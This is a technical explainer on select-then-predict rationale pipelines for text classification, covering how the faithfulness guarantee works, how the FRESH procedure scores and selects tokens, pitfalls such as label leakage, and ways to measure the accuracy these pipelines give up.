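# Select-then-predict rationale pipelines and the accuracy they give up for faithfulness

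## What a select-then-predict pipeline is and what it guarantees

A select-then-predict pipeline is a text classifier with two parts. A selector reads the whole text and picks out a short piece of it, and a predictor then assigns the label from that piece alone. Researchers build classifiers this way so that the words shown to a user as the explanation are the only words the predictor had. More commonly, one model reads everything, and the words that seem to have mattered are highlighted afterwards. That approach is simpler and usually more accurate, but the highlighted words may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

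*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) shows the problem on a real film review whose writer concludes "what a waste of time". A classifier trained on such reviews outputs 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Its attention layer gives each word position a weight and sums the positions' internal representations in proportion to those weights. A heatmap of the weights highlights "waste", as most people would expect. Jain and Wallace then searched for weights as different as possible from the learned ones that would leave the output unchanged. One set they found emphasizes "was" and still yields 0.01. Randomly shuffling the learned weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The two heatmaps cannot both be right about which word was responsible, and we cannot use the prediction to choose between them because it is the same for both.

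Suppose a select-then-predict pipeline handles the same review. Its selector picks "what a waste of time", five of the review's 51 words, and its predictor labels the review negative from those words alone. The predictor could not have relied on the remark about leaving the theatre, because it never received that remark.

The selected piece is the **rationale**. It consists of tokens, the words or word fragments into which a language model splits its input. A **full-input model** is a classifier trained and run on the whole text, like the one behind the heatmap. Many pipelines also contain a **support model**, a classifier trained on full texts and used only to score each token's importance. The selector uses these scores to choose the rationale.

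*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines **faithfulness** as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and **plausibility** as how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. That may be worse than no explanation, since the judge will trust it.

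Faithfulness in this broad sense is hard to establish because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, and the indirect tests researchers use can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still calls it an open validation problem. For select-then-predict pipelines, the literature has settled on a narrower definition that a designer can meet. Under the definition in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), highlighted text is faithful if it was provably the predictor's only input.

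### Why scores inside a full-input model mislead

The problem with the heatmap starts before the attention layer, because the model has already mixed information from different words by then. Modern language models turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then update every vector layer by layer using the vectors around it. In the resulting contextual representation, the vector at the position of "waste" may carry information from "theater", "sleep" or any other word in the review. A weight on that vector therefore applies to the whole mixture, but the heatmap shows it as the weight of the single word "waste".

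Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how far the mixing goes in BERT, the language model that most of the pipelines discussed here use. They ran 408 short texts through it and used gradients (how strongly an output responds to a small change in an input) to estimate how much each token contributes to each vector. After the first layer, a token's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6%. After the twelfth and last layer it was 10.7%, and at 30% of positions some other token contributed more. A linear transformation could still recover the original token from 93% of the last-layer vectors. So the vector at "waste" remains recognisable as belonging to "waste" even though most of its content came from other tokens, which may be why the heatmaps look so natural.

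The same paper contains a proof that attention weights are often not unique. Each attention head in BERT works with vectors of 64 numbers, so when a text is longer than 65 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output. For a text of *n* tokens, the weights can vary in at least *n* − 64 − 1 independent directions without changing the output (the last 1 is subtracted because the weights must add up to one). For a 300-token review, that is at least 235 directions.

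Jain and Wallace's own measurements also suggest that mixing information between words is one reason attention and gradients rank words differently. On IMDB film reviews, they measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical. It averaged 0.37 in a recurrent network, where each position's vector depends on its neighbours, and about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes every word separately before averaging.

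In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) found that attention predicts a component's importance, but only noisily, and that rankings based on gradients often do better. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that the findings against attention do not rule it out as an explanation in every case, and they proposed four tests for when it might serve as one. One of those tests also found alternative weights, which suggests that attention is at least not always faithful.

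Scores based on gradients, or on the change in output after deleting a word, do refer to the input words themselves, but they don't settle the matter either. Any heatmap gives each word its own number, and Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this is only valid if the words contribute independently, which the words in a phrase like "not bad" plainly don't.

### Where the design came from

The select-then-predict design predates this debate. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) wanted short explanations that were enough on their own to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. One of their data sets consists of beer reviews with separate star ratings for look, smell and other aspects. For a beer with five stars for look, the rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". They called the two components the generator and the encoder; later papers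 mostly call them the selector and the predictor.

Lei and colleagues trained the selector and predictor together from the ratings alone, with no labels for which words to select. The training objective combined the predictor's error with a penalty for each selected word and another for breaking the selection into scattered fragments. Because each word is either selected or not, a selection can't be improved through small, continuous changes. There are also too many possible selections to try them all, with 2⁵¹, or more than two quadrillion, for the 51-word film review. Lei and colleagues therefore used a form of reinforcement learning. They sampled a few selections for each text and adjusted the selector towards those with lower total error and penalties.

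This works, but unreliably, because the selector can learn only from the predictor's success and the predictor can learn only from what the selector passes on. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026), which still trains the two components together, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) reran the 2016 method on sentences labelled positive or negative and got scores from 0.49 to 0.83 out of 1, depending on the random seed. In many of the attempts to tune it, the selector ended up keeping the entire document or nothing.

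FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding) trains the parts separately. A support model scores the tokens, a simple rule turns the scores into a rationale, and a new classifier trains on the rationales only. The name "select-then-predict" covers jointly and separately trained pipelines, and both have the same guarantee.

### What the guarantee covers

A select-then-predict pipeline guarantees that **the predictor used no text outside the rationale**. If *x* is the text, *s*(*x*) the tokens the selector chooses and *p* the predictor, the pipeline's output is *p*(*s*(*x*)). The output depends on *x* only through *s*(*x*), so two reviews with the same rationale get the same label, however different the rest of their text is. This holds no matter how complicated the predictor is, so a designer can use a large neural network as the predictor without weakening the guarantee.

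The predictor can receive information besides the selected text. In the question-answering tasks that Jain and colleagues tested, it also receives the question, and only the passage goes through the selector. Dai and Goebel replace the unselected tokens with zeros and then add the usual position markers, so the predictor can tell where in the text the selected words stood.

The guarantee applies only to the predictor, because the selector reads the entire input. Changing a word outside the rationale can still change the pipeline's label by changing which words the selector picks.

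Jain and colleagues concede that their method cannot readily explain why the selector chose one rationale over another. Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on social attribution uses an invented example to show how serious this can be. The review in the example reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In the training data, "Iran" is associated with negative reviews more strongly than "disappointed" is. A selector trained to imitate human highlighting may respond to "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, because people tend to highlight words like that. The predictor then answers "negative", but if "Iran" is replaced with "Hawaii", the answer becomes positive. A user who sees only "disappointed" has an explanation that meets the guarantee but hides the word that decided the outcome. In the extreme case, known as label leakage, the selector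 signals the label through its choice of tokens, regardless of what they mean.

When the stages are trained separately, as in FRESH, the selector is not optimized to work with a particular predictor. The selection is still not transparent, because the support model was trained on the labels and could have learned the same association with "Iran".

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence of how opaque selection is in practice. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, they replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and compared the rationales that two jointly trained pipelines selected. Among cases where the predicted label stayed the same, the rationale changed in 33.5% for one pipeline and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable pipeline, about 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one.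 Graduate students with a background in machine learning then studied ten of the models' decisions and tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, barely better than guessing. The study is small and did not include FRESH, but it suggests that seeing a model's rationale does little to help people predict the next one.

Jain and colleagues also concede that they do not clearly understand how the predictor uses the rationale. The predictor is usually another BERT, which mixes the five words of "what a waste of time" just as it would mix the 51 words of the full review. The pipeline cannot show whether "waste" alone would have been enough, and FRESH has no step for pruning a rationale further once the selector has produced it. But the user has far fewer words in which to look for the reason.

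### Why the importance scores need not be faithful

The faithfulness guarantee makes no assumption about how the selector chooses text, so it would hold even for a selector that drew words at random. The selector's scores only determine which text the predictor receives. Jain and colleagues could therefore use attention weights and gradients as scores, despite much evidence that attention weights are not faithful, without having to defend either as an account of what the support model did.

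This works because the rationale explains the decision of the predictor, which is a different model from the support model that produced the scores. Even if the two models assign a review different labels, the rationale is still all the text behind the predictor's label, though it doesn't explain the support model's label.

Bad scores lower accuracy without making the explanation less faithful. If the selector passes the predictor only "after 15 minutes watching the movie", the explanation is perfectly faithful, but the predictor has almost nothing to go on and will often be wrong.

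### The accuracy price

Even with good scores, hiding most of a text can lower accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast this with people, who can highlight the reasons for a decision without deciding any worse because they read everything first. A select-then-predict pipeline makes its final decision after the text is hidden, so the predictor can't use anything the selector wrongly left out.

Most of the studies measure performance by macro F1. For each class, precision (*P*) is the share of the texts the model assigns to the class that belong there, and recall (*R*) is the share of the texts in the class that the model assigns to it. The class's F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Macro F1, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) defines it, is the plain average of these scores over all classes, so failure on a rare class lowers it as much as failure on a common one. If 90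 of 100 reviews are positive and 10 are negative, a classifier that labels every review positive has an accuracy of 0.90 but a macro F1 of about 0.47.

A pipeline's **accuracy drop** is the full-input model's score minus the predictor's score on the same test set, where both are the same kind of classifier. On the labelled sentences mentioned above, Jain and colleagues' full-input model reached a macro F1 of 0.90 in 2020. Their best FRESH predictor, which received a fifth of each sentence, reached 0.81, a drop of 0.09.

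## Building a pipeline step by step

Jain and colleagues got that predictor by training ordinary classifiers one after the other, with no reinforcement learning. Their procedure, FRESH, has six steps:

1. Train the support model. Take a BERT that has already learned general English and train it further on the full texts and their labels.
2. Run the support model on every text and compute an importance score for each token from its attention weights or gradients.
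3. Apply a fixed rule, such as "keep the highest-scoring fifth of the tokens", to turn each text's scores into a rationale.
4. Build a new data set that pairs each rationale with the label of the text it came from.
5. Train the predictor on these pairs only, starting from another copy of the original BERT.
6. For each new text, repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same support model, the same scores and the same rule, and give the predictor the result.

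Step 5 trains a separate predictor on the rationales so that the fragments it has to label resemble its training data. The support model is also a classifier and could label the rationales itself, but it has trained only on whole texts, and a rationale can be a string like "thin shines". *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) points out that when a model does badly on an input with parts removed, the cause may be that the relevant words are gone, or merely that the input looks unlike anything in its training data.

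### Scoring the tokens

BERT puts a special classification token, usually written CLS, in front of every text, and the classifier computes the label from that token's final vector. The attention weights that CLS gives to the other positions are therefore a natural choice of score. Jain and colleagues use the weights in the penultimate layer, which is the eleventh of twelve in BERT-base, the smaller standard version. Each layer has *H* = 12 attention heads with separate weights, and the score averages over them:

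*a*(*j*) = (1/*H*) · Σₕ *α*ₕ(CLS, *j*)

Here *α*ₕ(CLS, *j*) is the weight that head *h* gives to position *j* when it updates CLS. When BERT splits a word *w* into several pieces, the word's score is the sum over them:

*s*(*w*) = Σ *a*(*j*), over all pieces *j* of *w*

If BERT splits "unwatchable" into three pieces with weights of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.03, the word scores 0.12. Summing the weights makes the selector keep or drop whole words, but it also favours words that BERT splits into many pieces. CLS gives some of its weight to itself and to the end-of-text marker. The builder has to leave both out of the ranking because neither is part of the original text.

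For gradient scores, Jain and colleagues give no formula and cite *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), which uses the size of the derivative of a class score with respect to a word's embedding. The embedding is the list of numbers that the model looks up for a token before its first layer, 768 of them in BERT-base. Let *x*ⱼ be the embedding at position *j* and *S* the support model's score for the class it predicts. The gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*ⱼ then also consists of 768 numbers, one per embedding dimension, and *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) points out that somebody has to decide how to combine them into one. There are two common ways:

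magnitude: *s*(*j*) = ‖∂*S*/∂*x*ⱼ‖

input times gradient: *s*(*j*) = *x*ⱼ · ∂*S*/∂*x*ⱼ

The magnitude is the length of the gradient vector, while the product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In both cases, one backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all tokens. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) specifies that this pass starts from the prediction, whereas in training it starts from the loss, a measure of error that depends on the true label.

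Unlike the magnitude, the product can be negative. According to *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019), a negative value means that the feature counts towards other labels. Suppose the support model predicts "positive" for a review that praises the acting and calls the plot thin. The word "thin" may have a large magnitude but a negative product. A selector that ranks tokens by the raw product would then put "thin" last, while one that ignores the sign might put it near the top. The builder should choose between these rankings deliberately, because the choice determines whether rationales can contain evidence against the predicted label.

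Later experiments use a few more scorers. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, rebuilt FRESH with five, and the choice made a large difference to accuracy. Besides plain attention and input times gradient, they tried scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight:

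*s*(*j*) = *a*(*j*) · ∂*S*/∂*a*(*j*)

They also tried integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of inputs between an empty baseline *b* (here all zeros) and the real text *x*:

*s*(*j*) = (*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ⱼ d*t*

In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over a fixed number of steps. The fifth scorer, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the baseline.

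### Turning scores into a rationale

A **top-k rationale** consists of the *k* highest-scoring tokens, wherever they appear in the text. A **contiguous rationale** is the span of *k* consecutive tokens with the highest total score. The selector finds it by sliding a *k*-token window along the text and adding up the scores inside the window at each position.

Take an invented review, "The plot is thin but the acting shines", with these scores:

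| The | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | shines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .02 | .10 | .03 | .25 | .15 | .02 | .13 | .30 |

With *k* = 2, the top-k rule picks "shines" (.30) and "thin" (.25), so the rationale is "thin … shines". It includes one word of criticism and one of praise but leaves out what each refers to.

Of the seven possible two-word spans, "acting shines" has the highest total, .43, so it becomes the contiguous rationale. It reads better and shows the user what shines, but it drops the criticism. The runner-up is "thin but" at .40. If the support model had scored "thin" at .29 instead of .25, the selector would have kept the criticism and dropped the praise, and the predictor's answer might well have changed. A contiguous rationale would need a *k* of at least 5 to include both opinions ("thin but the acting shines").

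The builder can give the predictor a top-k rationale either as the selected words joined in their original order, such as "thin shines", or as the full text with a blank in place of each missing word. Blanks preserve some sentence structure, but Jethani and colleagues warn that a model retrained on such inputs can learn to predict the label from the positions of the blanks, a form of label leakage. Joining the words removes most of this positional information, though the choice of words can still carry a signal about the label.

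Because texts vary in length, builders usually set *k* as a percentage. Chrysostomou and Aletras kept 20% of each sentence in SST, the Stanford collection of single sentences from film reviews, 2% of each full-length review in IMDB and 10% of each Yelp review. The average SST sentence has 17 words and the average IMDB review about 241, so the selector keeps three or four words from the SST sentence and about five from the IMDB review. Rounding matters at these lengths because 20% of 17 is 3.4, and keeping four words instead of three adds a third more text.

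### Using the rule directly or training a tagger

In the six steps above, the selector ends with the rule from step 3. Jain and colleagues also describe a version that adds a tagger. They label each token the rule selects 1 and the rest 0, then train the tagger to predict these labels from the full text. The tagger then selects tokens in new texts, which no longer need to go through the support model.

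The tagger brought no gain in their experiments, so leaving it out is the sensible default. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) also left it out when using FRESH as a baseline. It gave the predictor rationales from integrated gradients directly and described this as a stronger variant than those in the original paper. A tagger also gives less control over rationale length, because it decides on each token separately and may select more or fewer than *k* tokens.

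A tagger is still worth training because it can learn from passages that people have marked as evidence, which no fixed rule can do. It also replaces a compute-heavy scorer with a single pass through a model.

### Keeping the question visible

Some tasks come with a second text. In reading comprehension, for example, the model has to use a passage to judge whether an answer to a question is right. If the selector treated the question and passage as one text, it might use its whole budget on the passage. The predictor would then receive "moved to Leeds in 1931" with nothing to indicate whether the question was about where somebody lived or when they were born.

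This is why Jain and colleagues keep the question out of the selection. In code, that means running the support model on the question and passage together, discarding the question's scores, and applying the rule to the passage's scores. The percentage for *k* should be calculated from the passage alone. To avoid misleading the user, the display should show the question as well as the rationale.

### Texts longer than 512 tokens

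BERT accepts at most 512 word pieces, including its own markers. Many film reviews and most scientific articles are longer. The easiest solution is to cut off the end, but then the selector can't choose any of the text that was cut. If a reviewer gives the verdict in the last paragraph, the rationale will miss it however good the selector's scores are.

Another option is to split the text into windows and score each separately. Attention scores are then hard to compare across windows, because the weights add up to one within each window. A window of plot summary gets as much total weight as one containing the verdict, so its highest-weighted words may outrank better evidence elsewhere.

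Chan and colleagues avoided both problems by using BigBird, a relative of BERT that takes inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, for every model in the pipeline. In principle, only the support model needs the long input, since a fifth of a 2,500-token article is 500 tokens, which fits into an ordinary BERT. However, mixing models this way prevents a clean measurement of the accuracy drop, which requires comparing the predictor with a full-input model of the same kind.

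### Published training settings

Neither classifier needs unusual settings. The table lists the settings from two published reimplementations, one by Chrysostomou and Aletras using BERT-base and one by Chan and colleagues using BigBird.

| Setting | BERT-base rebuild | BigBird rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 for BERT, 0.0001 for the classification layer | 0.00002 |
| Passes over the training data | 3 for the support model, 5 for the predictor | at most 10, stopping early after 5 without improvement |
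| Scorers | the five described above | integrated gradients with 3 steps |
| Random seeds | 5 | 3 |

Chrysostomou and Aletras used the AdamW optimizer, raised the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of the first pass through the training data, and capped the norm of each gradient update at 1. For both classifiers, they kept the version with the lowest loss on a development set of labelled texts held back from training. They ran all their experiments on one Tesla V100 graphics card. Chan and colleagues trained with an effective batch size of 32.

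A builder who compares two scorers on one run each could easily pick the worse one, because results vary with the random seed. Over five seeds, the standard deviation of Chrysostomou and Aletras's predictors on SST was between 0.3 and 1.0 points of macro F1 (out of 100) with top-k rationales. On Amazon reviews of musical instruments, it reached 4.7 points with input times gradient.

### Computing gradients for the true label

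The 2015 definition that Jain and colleagues cite takes the derivative of the score for the *gold-standard* class, meaning the correct label. That is fine for studying a model, but in a pipeline it lets the correct label influence the selection. The mistake is easy to make because the training data contains the correct labels and the usual training code already computes gradients from them.

Suppose a data set consists only of reviews like the one above, each with one word of praise and one of criticism. Half are labeled positive and half negative, and nothing in the text indicates which, so no classifier can do better than 50%. If the selector uses input times gradient for the true label, with *k* = 1, it picks "shines" when the label is positive and "thin" when it is negative. A predictor trained on these rationales gets every review right. The predictor has learned nothing about reviews,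 but its explanations still meet the faithfulness guarantee.

Jethani and colleagues proved that when a scoring method has access to the true label, the selected part of the input can predict the label better than the whole input does. Their example is a hospital note containing "pt denies chest pain". A model might estimate a 55% chance of readmission from the full note, but 80% from a selection that omits "denies". They also proved that a method without access to the true label cannot beat the full input on average. A predictor that scores clearly above the full-input model is therefore a reason to check the selector's code.

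The remedy is to take gradients for the class that the support model predicts, as Chrysostomou and Aletras did. This also lets the pipeline run on new texts, whose true labels are unknown. However, Jethani and colleagues showed that a scorer based on the predicted class can still leave out evidence against that class, which makes the prediction look more certain than the full text would justify.

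The mistake is harmless in the common case where there are only two classes and the selector ranks tokens by the magnitude of the probability's gradient. The two probabilities add up to one, so their gradients are equal and opposite, and the selector picks the same words for either label. The error then stays hidden until somebody reuses the code with three classes or switches to input times gradient. Attention weights don't depend on a choice of class, so this mistake can't occur in a selector based on them.

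### Scoring texts that the support model has memorised

In the plain procedure, the support model scores the same texts it was trained on. After a few training passes, it may predict the correct label for nearly all of them, partly because it has memorized them, and this brings back the leak from the previous mistake. On new SST sentences, the support model gets about one in ten wrong, so at test time the predictor receives some rationales that support the wrong label, which were rare in its training data.

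The scores may also differ between training examples and unseen ones. Shokri and colleagues tried to infer from a model's explanation of an example whether the model had been trained on it. They computed Σ(*v*ᵢ − *μ*)² for an explanation with values *v*₁ to *v*ₙ and mean *μ*, and guessed "training example" when the result was below a threshold. This often worked for gradient explanations, because training examples tend to lie further from the model's decision boundary, where the values vary less. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such privacy attacks, reports that the strength of the effect depends on overfitting, the number of input features and the number of classes.

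Neither work studied rationale pipelines. If memorising only shrank all of a text's scores by the same factor, the ranking and the rationale would stay the same. The concern about memorising is therefore plausible but unproven for FRESH, while the point about predicted labels follows from the procedure itself.

Older language-processing pipelines have a standard remedy called jackknifing. *A Simple Joint Model for Improved Contextual Neural Lemmatization* (2019) describes it for a system that first tags words with their grammatical features and then uses the tags to find dictionary forms. Jackknifing splits the training data into parts, trains a tagger on all parts but one, and uses it to tag the part left out. This is repeated until every part has been tagged by a model that never trained on it, and the second stage is then trained on those tags. The paper reports that the system was "quite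 ineffective" without jackknifing.

For FRESH with five parts, a builder would train five support models to produce the training rationales and a sixth, on all the data, to score new texts. Since each of the first five trains on 80% of the texts, step 1 takes about five times as much compute as training a single support model. Agić and Schluter (2017), in *How (not) to train a dependency parser*, tested jackknifing on 26 languages and found that the customary ten parts are not always best, so it is worth trying different numbers. Stopping the support model's training early is a precaution that takes less compute. Chrysostomou and Aletras train for three passes and keep the version with the lowest development loss, which both help, though neither removes the problem.

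### Testing on differently selected rationales

The predictor learns to classify the kind of fragment it trains on. If the training rationales are top-k selections like "thin shines" and the test rationales are spans like "acting shines", part of any loss in accuracy comes from the switch rather than from hiding text. Changing the scorer, *k*, the rounding, or how the program joins the words between training and testing causes the same problem.

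A subtler version of this mistake can occur with a tagger. If the builder trains the predictor on the rule's rationales but uses the tagger's at test time, the predictor doesn't learn to handle the tagger's errors. The builder should train it on the tagger's output instead, preferably for texts that weren't in the tagger's training data. Any approximation must also be the same in training and evaluation. Chan and colleagues, for example, cut integrated gradients to three steps in both to save time.

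Researchers sometimes deliberately give a predictor a different percentage of the text in testing than in training. When Chrysostomou and Aletras tested predictors on a new data set, they used the percentage chosen for that data set. For example, a predictor trained on 2% of each IMDB review received 20% of each SST sentence, because 2% of an SST sentence would be about a third of a word.

### The cost of running two models

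A finished pipeline keeps two models in memory. With BERT-base that means about 220 million parameters instead of 110 million. The predictor also can't start until the selector has finished.

The compute required depends mostly on the scorer. Attention scores need one forward pass through the support model. The predictor's pass takes less compute because its input is shorter, so with a 20% rationale the pipeline uses roughly 1.2 times the compute of a full-input model. That saving disappears if the program pads every rationale to the length of the original text.

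Gradient scores add a backward pass. If that takes about as much compute as a forward pass, the pipeline uses roughly 2.2 times the compute of the full-input model. Integrated gradients repeats both passes at every step, so the total is about 100 times with the usual default of 50 steps and about six times with Chan and colleagues' three. Scorers that delete one token at a time and measure the change typically need a forward pass per token, or some 240 for an average IMDB review. A tagger needs one pass regardless of which scorer produced its training labels, so it can reduce the total to about 1.2 times even for these pipelines.

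## Measuring how much accuracy the pipeline costs

A drop of 0.09 can be minor or ruinous, depending on how far the full-input model was above guessing to begin with. The accuracy drop is only one of three simple ways to state the cost. In the formulas below, S_full is the full-input model's score, S_rationale the predictor's and S_chance a guesser's:

accuracy drop = S_full − S_rationale

share retained = S_rationale / S_full

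share retained above chance = (S_rationale − S_chance) / (S_full − S_chance)

Suppose two pipelines have identical scores, but one works on a task with two equally common classes and the other on a task with ten:

| | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Full-input model | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Predictor | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy drop | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Share retained | 76% | 76% |
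| Share retained above chance | 15% | 72% |

With two classes, random guessing scores 0.50, so the predictor's accuracy of 0.53 is barely better than chance. The predictor has lost nearly all of the full-input model's advantage over guessing. The share of accuracy retained makes this loss look smaller because it includes the 0.50 that guessing alone would achieve.

Real results can also look very different depending on the formula. In Jain and colleagues' results on SST, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.81, so the pipeline retained 90% of the score but only 78% of the part above chance. Jacovi and Goldberg use the percentage increase in error, which is 90% here because the error rose from 0.10 to 0.19.

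The right value for S_chance depends on the metric. Randomly guessing each class as often as it occurs gets a macro F1 of about 1/*K* with *K* classes, because each class's precision and recall both equal its share of the texts. Always guessing the most common class scores lower. On the test set of MultiRC, a reading-comprehension data set, 57% of the examples have the same label, so always guessing that label gets a macro F1 of only 0.36.

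The third formula also becomes unstable when the full-input model scores close to chance. If that model scores 0.55 and chance is 0.50, a change of 0.01 in the predictor's score moves the result by 20 percentage points. It is best to publish the raw scores along with any ratio.

### Controls

The full-input model should have the same architecture as the predictor and get the same amount of tuning, because a badly trained one makes any pipeline's accuracy loss look too small. Jain and colleagues used the same pretrained model for both on each data set and kept the version with the best development score. They trained only its top two layers, which keeps the comparison even, but full training might improve the full-input model more than the predictor.

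A second control is a predictor trained and tested on random rationales of the same length. The gap between its score and the pipeline's shows how much the selector adds over choosing an arbitrary part of the text. Jain and colleagues ran this control with human readers in place of the predictor. They showed rationales from 100 film reviews to three people each and took the majority answer. Readers got 92% right from FRESH's contiguous rationales and 84% from random spans of the same length. With scattered words the gap was much wider, at 87% against 65%. A reviewer's opinion tends to show in any long passage, so a good score from 30% of a film review is weak evidence of good selection.

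In tasks where the predictor always sees a question, some of its score may come from the question alone. You can measure how much by training a classifier on the questions without the passages. If that classifier reaches 0.60 on a balanced two-class task, then 0.60 is a better value for S_chance than 0.50.

The comparison also needs several random seeds and a significance test. Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that the two models vary equally, divides the difference between the mean scores by its standard error:

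*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

*m*, *s* and *n* are each model's mean score, standard deviation and number of seeds. If each model has five seeds and a standard deviation of 1 point out of 100, the standard error of the difference is 0.63 points, and a drop has to exceed about 1.5 points to be significant at the 5% level. If both models varied as much as the least stable predictor on the musical-instrument reviews, which had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, the threshold would be about 7 points.

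Jain and colleagues used this test to compare selecting a fixed percentage of each text with spreading one word budget over the whole data set. They report no significant difference, but five of the 19 usable comparisons in their appendix have p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one. All five involve contiguous rationales.

Varying the random seed shows only the randomness of training. A small test set adds further uncertainty. Jain and colleagues' film-review data set has 199 test reviews, so a drop of 0.01 is about two reviews.

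The builder should choose among pipeline variants on development data. Suppose four variants are equally good, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the four scores will on average be about 1 point above the variants' true level, so reporting the best variant on the test set understates the drop by about a point. Jain and colleagues highlight the best of four FRESH variants by test score in their main table. On SST this probably matters little, because two variants tied at 0.81.

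### Why hiding text can raise a score

Jain and colleagues describe the full-text score as an upper bound on the pipeline's score. This is true if the full-text classifier is perfect. The rationale is computed from the input, so a classifier with the full text could match any pipeline's score by running the same selector and predictor.

The pipeline can lose accuracy because its classifier must make the same prediction for every text that shares a rationale. Given a text *x*, the best possible classifier picks the most probable label and is right with probability max P(*y* | *x*), where the maximum is over labels *y*. Given only a rationale *r*, it is right with probability max P(*y* | *r*), where P(*y* | *r*) is the average of P(*y* | *x*) over all texts with that rationale. The maximum of an average can't exceed the average of the maxima, so the best accuracy from rationales can't exceed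 the best accuracy from full texts. For example, if two equally common texts share a rationale, and one is positive with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2, the best accuracy is 0.85 from the full texts but 0.55 from the rationale. No accuracy is lost when all texts with the same rationale have the same most probable label.

A trained classifier can become more accurate when it sees less of the input. One reason is that a model with limited training data picks up accidental associations with irrelevant words, and hiding those words removes their influence. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) trained a BERT model on full MultiRC passages. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 74% when they tested it on only the sentences that people had marked as evidence. The model had never trained on such extracts, so it could not have learned to infer the answer from which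 sentences were marked.

Truncation can also make the accuracy drop negative, even when selection itself has no benefit. If the full-input model cuts off every review after 512 word pieces but the selector processes the whole review, the predictor may receive a verdict that was missing from the full-input model's text. Jain and colleagues avoided this on film reviews, some over 2,000 tokens long, by encoding them in 512-token segments and combining the results with a recurrent network.

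Jethani and colleagues point out that when a predictor beats the full-input model, the gain can come from either better learning with fewer inputs or label leakage, and that the two are hard to tell apart with finite data. Carton and colleagues suggest using two tests to get low and high estimates of the rationales' value. Testing rationales on a model trained only on full texts understates their value because the model hasn't seen such fragments before, while testing on a model trained with rationales may overstate it because that model can learn to exploit leaks. In e-SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs with human-marked evidence, annotators had different instructions depending on the label they had chosen. A model trained with those rationales reached nearly 100% accuracy, which Carton and colleagues attribute to probable leakage.

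### A zero drop with a useless explanation

The following invented set of 100 reviews shows how leakage distorts the measured cost:

| Review | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| good film | 40 | positive |
| bad film | 40 | negative |
| not good film | 10 | negative |
| not bad film | 10 | positive |

A full-input model can get all 100 reviews right. Now suppose the selector may pass on only one word, and always picks "good" or "bad". The predictor's best strategy is to answer "positive" for "good" and "negative" for "bad". It gets the 80 plain reviews right and the 20 with "not" wrong, so its accuracy is 80%.

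A better selector picks "not" whenever the review contains it. The predictor then gets all 80 plain reviews right. When it receives "not", the review is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it can only guess and gets 10 of the 20 right. Overall accuracy is 90%.

A third selector picks "not" for "not good film", "film" for "not bad film", and "good" or "bad" for the rest. In training, a selected "not" always comes with a negative label and a selected "film" with a positive one. The predictor learns this and scores 100%. Yet "film" occurs in every review, so it is no evidence of the film's quality. To make this choice, the selector must first work out the label from the full text, and the predictor just infers the label from that choice.

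A selector that doesn't leak the label can also reach 100% accuracy if it may select two words, by passing on "good film", "bad film", "not good" or "not bad". Both this pipeline and the leaking one have an accuracy drop of zero, and both meet the faithfulness guarantee. But for "not bad film", this pipeline shows the user "not bad", while the leaking one shows "film". A small accuracy drop alone therefore doesn't show that the explanations are good.

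These scores apply when the program joins the selected words. If it marks each hidden word with a blank, the score is 100% even with the selector that always picks "good" or "bad", because a blank before "good" reveals the "not".

### Leakage in trained pipelines

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) described the problem early on with a toy example. The selector picks the first word of a text when the label is 0 and the last word when it is 1. The rationale is as short as possible and predicts the label perfectly, but it doesn't explain the label.

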